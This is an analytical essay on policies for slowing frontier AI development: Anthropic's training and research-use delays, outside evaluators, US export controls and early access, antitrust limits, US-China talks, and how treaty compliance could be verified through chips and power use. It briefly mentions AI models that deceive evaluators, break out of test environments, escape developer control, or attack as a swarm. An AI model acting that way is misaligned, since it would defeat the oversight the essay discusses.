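The other way is to relabel the work as safety research, which is exempt. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches notes that the essay doesn't mention anyone logging which jobs use the new model during Anthropic's own 14 days.

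Amodei also wants to govern the pace of development more broadly. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes the two methods he considers. A law could limit the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities, or it could block models that reach a certain capability level without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second. Lifland prefers the first, and thinks that contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is immature. For the next year or two Lifland has the better argument, because auditors can count chips but have no agreed test of whether a safeguard is good enough. However, a compute limit also slows research on harmless capabilities.

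OpenAI published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become. A company would have to show that it could handle the risks at one level before moving to the next, starting with whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI would track progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. The proposal doesn't set a numerical limit or a timetable, or say who would enforce it.

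### Outside evaluators

An evaluator with roughly the same access as an employee can check whether a company really waits 14 days or really moved its staff. Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would accept them too, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

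Evaluators make the other measures believable, though they don't slow anything by themselves. They also have almost no effect on the US lead over China. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing".

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders could not have established this from published benchmarks. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Companies can also stop inviting evaluators unless the law requires them to provide access.

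### Anthropic's proposals for a law

In June 2026, Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models with aircraft and called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The rules would apply to only a few companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that they would cover a developer only if it used more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research.

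By November, Amodei wanted the law to cover training and internal use as well as release. His five principles are:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block training, internal use or release.
3. Evaluators work inside each company.
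4. Companies wait before using a much better model to build its successors.
5. The government can block models whose safeguards don't match their capabilities.

He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points.

A draft bill that Anthropic showed to Congress, which leaked in October, was much weaker than the essay. Tech Trenches reports that only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic policy lead later promised to revise that part. Until Anthropic publishes a bill that matches the essay, legislators can't tell which version it would support.

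### Early access for the government

Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026, directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. A rejected draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

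Government testers know about attacks and weak points that companies have never seen, so even a month of testing could be useful. The developer would lose up to a month of sales but hardly any of its technical lead. But the tests cover only cyber abilities. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), notes that the NSA's director decides which models qualify. Because the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, it has a reason to keep some of the flaws a model finds for its own use. The process is classified, so the public might never find out if it did.

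### Export controls on Fable 5 and the dispute over licensing

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality that fast, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, after 19 days.

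The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* lists the terms Anthropic agreed to: looking actively for security risks, coordinating with the government on future models, reporting malicious activity and limiting Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. An unnamed White House official called the controls a last resort after hours of "begging them" to cooperate.

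The order's one real advantage is its speed. If a model on sale were helping criminals break into hospitals, the government would need to be able to stop it the same day. However, officials never disclosed a specific threat or published the criteria for lifting the ban. Export controls normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, and the Atlantic Council thinks they are poorly suited to switching off a service.

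Two weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) concluded from this that Washington had a new policy for the whole industry and had not singled out Anthropic. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also calls the system de facto licensing, and notes that the administration had still not published its framework by October. On paper there is no licensing system, because the June order requires no licence, clearance or permit (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

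In practice they are mostly right. A company that could lose its best product within 90 minutes has a strong reason to wait for approval it doesn't legally need. The present system delays releases as licensing would, but without the published criteria, deadline and right of appeal that an ordinary licensing system would provide.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new term for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

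- Internal controls watch a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models. They could still support a slowdown, because a company that audits its training runs can more easily prove that it has paused one. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord does not rule out Congress turning the layers into law later.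 Until then, the test of the accord is whether the outside auditors publish findings that embarrass a company.

### Why companies can't simply agree on a pace

A company may slow down on its own, but if it agrees with competitors to slow down, it may break the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat a plain agreement to produce less as illegal in itself, and that good intentions are unlikely to change that. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

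Antitrust risk therefore depends heavily on how an agreement is worded and structured. Companies are fairly safe if they jointly fund safety research and set their own timetables, but not if they promise each other to slow down. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* similarly distinguishes sharing information about vulnerabilities and incidents from discussing release dates or training budgets. Sharing such information resembles the exchange of cyber threat data, which regulators already accept.

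Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint is based on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Publicly agreeing with a rival's essay is weak evidence of a pact, but the case gives company lawyers a reason to advise silence.

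Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leaders from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues instead that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful.

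If cooperation is badly designed, AI companies could turn a shared safety standard into a promise not to exceed it. European carmakers worked together on technology to cut emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and paid about a billion dollars in fines, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*.

A law that set the same waiting period for every company would avoid the problem, since the companies would not need to agree on anything with each other. This gives them a good reason to want legislation, whatever their other motives.

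### Costs and warning signs

The table covers the case where every leading American company adopts the measure. For the two waiting periods, the smaller figure applies if half of China's speed depends on American progress, and the larger figure applies if none of it does.

| Measure | Cost in lead | Main other cost | What would show that it was failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release | Little or none | Lost sales, and unprotected outsiders | Attacks that use abilities only the restricted model had |
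| Release delay | Little or none | Lost sales | The model goes on sale with the faults testers found |
| Six-week training delay | A few days at most | Later products | No measurable gain in security or alignment by January |
| 14-day wait before research use | 1 to 4 weeks | Slower research | Capabilities keep improving at the old rate |
| 60–90-day wait | 1 to 5 months | Slower research | The same, or many small upgrades in place of large ones |
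| Evaluators inside companies | Almost none | Risk of leaks | An incident becomes public that they had missed |
| Government early access | Little or none | Up to 30 days' sales | Serious flaws emerge soon after approval |
| Sudden export controls | Little if brief | Customers' trust | Officials lift them without explaining what changed |
| White House accord | None | Auditing | Audits never find anything wrong |

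Evaluators are the obvious first step, because they cost little and make failures in the other measures easier to detect. Of the remaining measures, restricted release is the best choice for a model that is dangerous mainly because people could misuse it. It does very little if the model might escape its developer's control, and a limit on internal use is better in that case.

### Critics on both sides

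Some critics think such measures give the market to China or to a few American incumbents. Freedom Bunker mocks the idea that Beijing would adopt Amodei's speed limit too. It also quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, who objects that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The Fable 5 shutdown makes this a serious objection.

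The market argument is strongest against measures that stop sales. A foreign company that lost Fable 5 overnight in June had good reason to prefer an open-weight Chinese model, which no American official can switch off. The argument is much weaker against Anthropic's training delay, which left its existing models on sale. Customers who wanted something newer could also use Google's models, four of which (all Gemini 4) came out between mid-October and November 18.

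Other critics think the measures are too small to matter. Lifland wants a longer wait and an immediate pause in AI research, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

The second group is closer to the truth about the training delay. It would postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days, so it can't give China the market, and it can't make AI much safer unless the reassigned staff achieve a great deal. The 60-to-90-day wait is long enough to be worth debating. Even if Chinese developers didn't slow down at all, it would leave about two months of a seven-month lead by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. With a margin that thin, the government would need reliable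 measurements of the gap before it let an agency extend the wait.

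## Getting China to slow as well

A 60-to-90-day wait uses up the American lead only if Chinese developers keep working during it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with Beijing, assumes they would. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes him as saying in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Nobody has tested that assumption, because Washington has never publicly offered Beijing a joint slowdown on stated terms.

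### What Beijing says about the risks

In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, through which China hopes to help write global rules. He said the world must keep AI under human control. According to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", presumably a reference to American chip controls. He repeated the point about human control to Trump in September and November. He did not propose developing AI more slowly in any of the reported remarks.

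Around the start of September, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV posted the nearest thing to Chinese terms. As conditions for talks, it said negotiators should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and Washington should first show, through published criteria and outside audits, that any rules also bind American companies. It also raised the possibility of jointly testing, and perhaps regulating, capabilities that could do serious harm.

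The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, argues that the United States has mostly met the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. That assessment is generous, since the federal government still keeps its testing framework secret. But the think tank notes that this framework exempts Chinese open-weight models. Washington therefore restricts American models more than Chinese ones for now, and Beijing can't easily describe that as containment.

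The think tank also suggests a selfish reason for China to cooperate. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an American model that escaped and caused chaos in China would threaten its rule. The reasoning is sensible, though the think tank has no direct evidence that Chinese leaders see the danger this way.

Chinese specialists mostly want narrow cooperation. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, summarises what several of them wrote around the May summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposed exchanges on testing, joint exercises and ways to report incidents. She worried that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted agreed red lines on AI in nuclear command. Cai Cuihong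 of Fudan University said China would not accept rules that Washington wrote alone, and warned against using security to justify restrictions on open-source models.

None of these proposals would slow development, and Cai's warning would be a reason not to delay publishing weights. Some Chinese experts are much more alarmed. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements, includes a warning that AI could eventually replace humankind and cause its extinction.

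Chinese views of American restraint also vary more than the state newspapers' replies to Amodei suggest. Fudan University described Anthropic's earlier proposal for a coordinated pause without calling it a trick, and treated the company's refusal to pause alone as pragmatic. Beijing could use the same argument for refusing to pause first.

### What Chinese rules require and what companies do

Chinese officials have begun to list the dangers that worry American developers. The latest version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from the standards committee TC260, covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It also asks developers to check safety during training. *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, an Indian Express interview with the technology analyst Poe Zhao, explains that the framework is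 only guidance. But Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that such documents can preview technical standards and possibly regulation, and that China's most powerful internet regulator had guided work on the previous version.

China's binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. These companies may have to pass security assessments and register before launch, and regulators can inspect their training data and algorithms. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators a right to stay inside American laboratories while they develop models, but no outside evaluator has that right in China. A company that kept its strongest model for its own research would also seem to escape most of China's requirements, even though the model could speed up AI research at that stage.

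The Chinese government could probably enforce a slowdown if it wanted one. It has already told companies to hold off buying Nvidia's H200 chips, even though they badly needed the computing power.

Chinese AI companies have done less than the official documents call for. The Korea Times, citing Concordia AI, reports that only five of the ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year. Chinese research on frontier safety is growing faster, and the number of papers published each month rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. DeepSeek did not join a second round of domestic commitments in 2025.

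More recently, ByteDance created a safety department and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to headlines in Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China. A staged release applies to a finished model, as do DeepSeek's December policy and Moonshot's limits on cyber skills. No Chinese developer has announced a training delay for safety reasons. GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 are late because their developers lack chips and access to American models.

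### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The first official talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy officials who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The two countries agreed later that year that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but they held no further formal talks on AI risk for two years.

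Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The table separates joint commitments from those that only one government has described.

| Meeting | What they agreed | Who announced it | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 13–15 | To hold a government dialogue on AI | Both | Agenda, participants and date |
| Washington, late September | To discuss risks and benefits, with an exchange in or by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents | Both | What counts as an incident, and what happens after an alert |
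| Shenzhen, November 19 | That humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI | United States | Which decisions, and how to check |
| Shenzhen, November 19 | To create "joint guardrails" on AI | United States | Everything else |

China's official account of the May agreement is two paragraphs long. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman said the presidents had "constructive exchanges" and agreed to hold a dialogue. Bessent went further, saying the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks. In mid-September, The Korea Times was still describing the talks as about to resume.

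The September texts are more specific. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely. They differ mainly in that the White House promised the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese State Council "in" November, and that the Americans used Trump's term, "super intelligence". Neither statement limits how either country trains, uses or releases models, or provides for inspections. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) accordingly describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

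Trump said before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. If he was right about China, neither president went in wanting a slowdown, but China hasn't confirmed his description of its position.

The incident channel could still prevent a crisis. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggests that either country could use the channel to warn of a rogue AI, or to explain that an autonomous system had done something that looked like an attack. A swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might break into a Chinese company, and Beijing would need to know quickly that nobody had ordered it. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of November 17, neither government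 had said who would staff the channel. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends regular, narrowly focused meetings, modelled on the two countries' talks about military encounters at sea.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models prior to release. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for coordination on safety. Back in Washington the next day, Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it.

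Trump announced the joint guardrails the same day. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. The remark was a real change for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China win. However, the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination and human control, and doesn't mention joint guardrails. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the promised dialogue in November. The presidents may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

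### Four proposals for going further

Outside experts have proposed steps ranging from a conversation to the threat of sabotage. The least demanding is the July 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier," in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The signatories did not specify how development should be paced. That probably made the petition easier to sign, but it gave governments no concrete proposal to negotiate.

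The Center for American Progress proposed a more practical agenda for the September talks: an emergency line, a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, a commitment to publish research on alignment and control, and a joint statement by the presidents about losing control of AI. The governments have since agreed on the emergency line and promised more talks, but they haven't announced a definition, a commitment to publish, or a group devoted to pacing. The commitment to publish stands out because it needs no inspectors, since anyone can see whether a laboratory publishes. The think tank wants American developers to publish even if Chinese developers don't, because safer Chinese models would benefit Americans too.

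*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and required approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would remain unrestricted, and people could keep using existing models. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would ban even another run of that size.

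MIRI's researchers think a treaty between the United States and China alone would not be enough, because the next country could catch up within a couple of years. They therefore propose putting pressure on other countries to join, and disrupting a dangerous project if sanctions fail. They admit that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty and that the United States would give up its technological lead under it.

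*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on deterrence, which doesn't require a signed agreement. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published it less than two months after Wang's advertisement about winning the AI War. They argue that a country close to dominating the world with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, with strikes on data centres. If every government expects this, none should try to gain such dominance. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

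| Proposal | Obligation | Means of checking | Answer to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| July petition | Governments support pacing | None given | None given |
| Center for American Progress | Talk, define threats and publish safety research | Publications are visible | Keep publishing some research anyway |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Stop large training runs and dangerous research | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews and whistleblowers | Sanctions, then disruption |
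| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Make no bid for AI dominance | Espionage | Sabotage |

Deterrence is appealing where trust is low, but it depends on both governments recognising when a project becomes intolerable. This is harder to recognise with AI, which improves with every release, than with a nuclear explosion. A government that relies on spies may attack too early or notice too late. Deterrence also does little to slow development before a project becomes intolerable. It would work better as a background threat that makes governments want a treaty than as a replacement for one.

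### What inspectors could count

To check a limit on training, inspectors would have to find the chips and the buildings that house them, then establish what the chips are doing.

New chips are the easiest to count, because few factories can make them and inspectors could record each one as it left. Existing chips are much harder to count, so Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory declarations, intelligence and surprise inspections. In China, inspectors would start with great uncertainty, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought in.

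Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. The table shows how much power three groups of H100 chips would draw and how soon each would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations. It also shows how long each would take to reach a limit 100 times higher, which might suit an agreement to slow the frontier instead of stopping it. The calculation assumes that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed.

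| Chips | Power | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 megawatts | 290 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years |
| 50,000 | 70 megawatts | 14 hours | 58 days |

A thousand chips could exceed MIRI's limit within a month while drawing no more power than a modest factory. That number is about 0.15% of Epoch AI's central estimate of how many chips have been smuggled into China. The same thousand chips would take eight years to exceed the higher limit, and anyone trying to exceed it quickly would have to use a data centre that satellites and electricity records could reveal. Countries could therefore verify a slowdown of the largest training runs much more easily than a complete halt.

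The owner of a large data centre can say that its chips are serving customers, so finding the centre isn't enough. The 50,000-chip centre could exceed MIRI's limit overnight. Scher and colleagues propose that monitors first establish whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because the model spends much of its training attempting problems, which looks a lot like answering customers' questions.

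Better algorithms are the hardest to detect. If they kept improving at the pace MIRI estimates, a training run of 10^24 operations could achieve within a year what now takes 1.6 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well, and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this. This is the treaty's weakest part, because a researcher can work out a better method with a few colleagues and hardly any chips, and Chinese employees who exposed a secret government project would take an enormous personal risk.

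### What inspection would give away

Every check reveals something a rival would like to know. A register of chips shows where a country's computing power is, so it is also a list of targets for anyone who adopts the deterrence scheme. Logs of training runs could reveal a developer's methods. An inspector with enough access to confirm what a model is doing might also be able to steal it, which would hurt the United States much more than China as long as American models are better.

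To declare its chips honestly, China would have to include the smuggled ones, and that would show American investigators where those chips ended up. Beijing would have little reason to declare them unless Washington promised not to punish the buyers or use the information to cut off the supply.

Inspectors could protect secrets by recording only chips and electricity, not code, but then they couldn't tell training from ordinary use. The governments could start with this crude count and add more intrusive checks if both found it reliable. MIRI's researchers also envisage reaching their full treaty in stages.

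### Whether a bigger lead would bring China to the table

Anthropic thinks Beijing will bargain more willingly once it is further behind in AI. McGuire reaches a similar conclusion in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. He expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith unless the US combines a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls.

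In the prisoner's dilemma example, where each country had an even chance of winning, racing was worth 3.3 to each and slowing together was worth 6. If a longer American lead cut China's chance of winning from a half to a fifth, racing would be worth only about 1.7 to China. Beijing should then accept a less attractive agreement than before, assuming that both sides can enforce it.

But racing is now worth about 4.9 to the United States, and it gains only 1.1 from an agreement instead of 2.7. A lead that makes China more willing to sign therefore also makes the United States less willing. Qian's conversations in Washington suggest that this is a serious problem, because people there always seemed to want a larger lead.

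China's willingness to agree also depends on the terms. An agreement that freezes each country at its current level gets worse for China as the US lead grows, because it makes that lead permanent. A common limit that China hasn't yet reached would let it catch up before stopping, so a larger US lead wouldn't make the agreement worse for China. Anyone who wants both a large lead and Chinese consent should therefore prefer a common limit, though the US would eventually give up its lead.

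Chip controls give Washington bargaining power only if it is prepared to relax them. The obvious trade is what Carnegie calls "chips for safety", in which China would make stronger safety commitments in exchange for chips. But Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping the controls, and Trump said in November that he would be content to sell China no chips at all. Beijing may also value access to American chips less than Washington assumes. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200s it is allowed to buy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, Lizzi C. Lee says each country wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. If the Chinese government thinks this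 way, it would respond to pressure by building its own chips.

The record of the talks doesn't clearly support either side. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former Biden administration official recalls that Beijing first rebuffed AI talks, partly because it resented export controls. It later agreed to them although the controls remained, because it realised that the world expected leadership and that talking had little downside. Beijing again sought cooperation despite controls in November 2026. It objected when the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to chips on November 16, but three days later Xi still asked Trump for closer coordination on AI safety.

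Pressure doesn't stop China from talking, but it is unknown whether pressure would stop China from accepting a real sacrifice, because nothing agreed so far requires either country to give up a chip or delay a model. Washington would learn more about Beijing's intentions from making a specific offer than from another year of argument. It could, for example, propose that both countries apply the same waiting period before using a new model for AI research, starting only when each can check the other. Making that offer would not reduce the US lead, even if Beijing refused.
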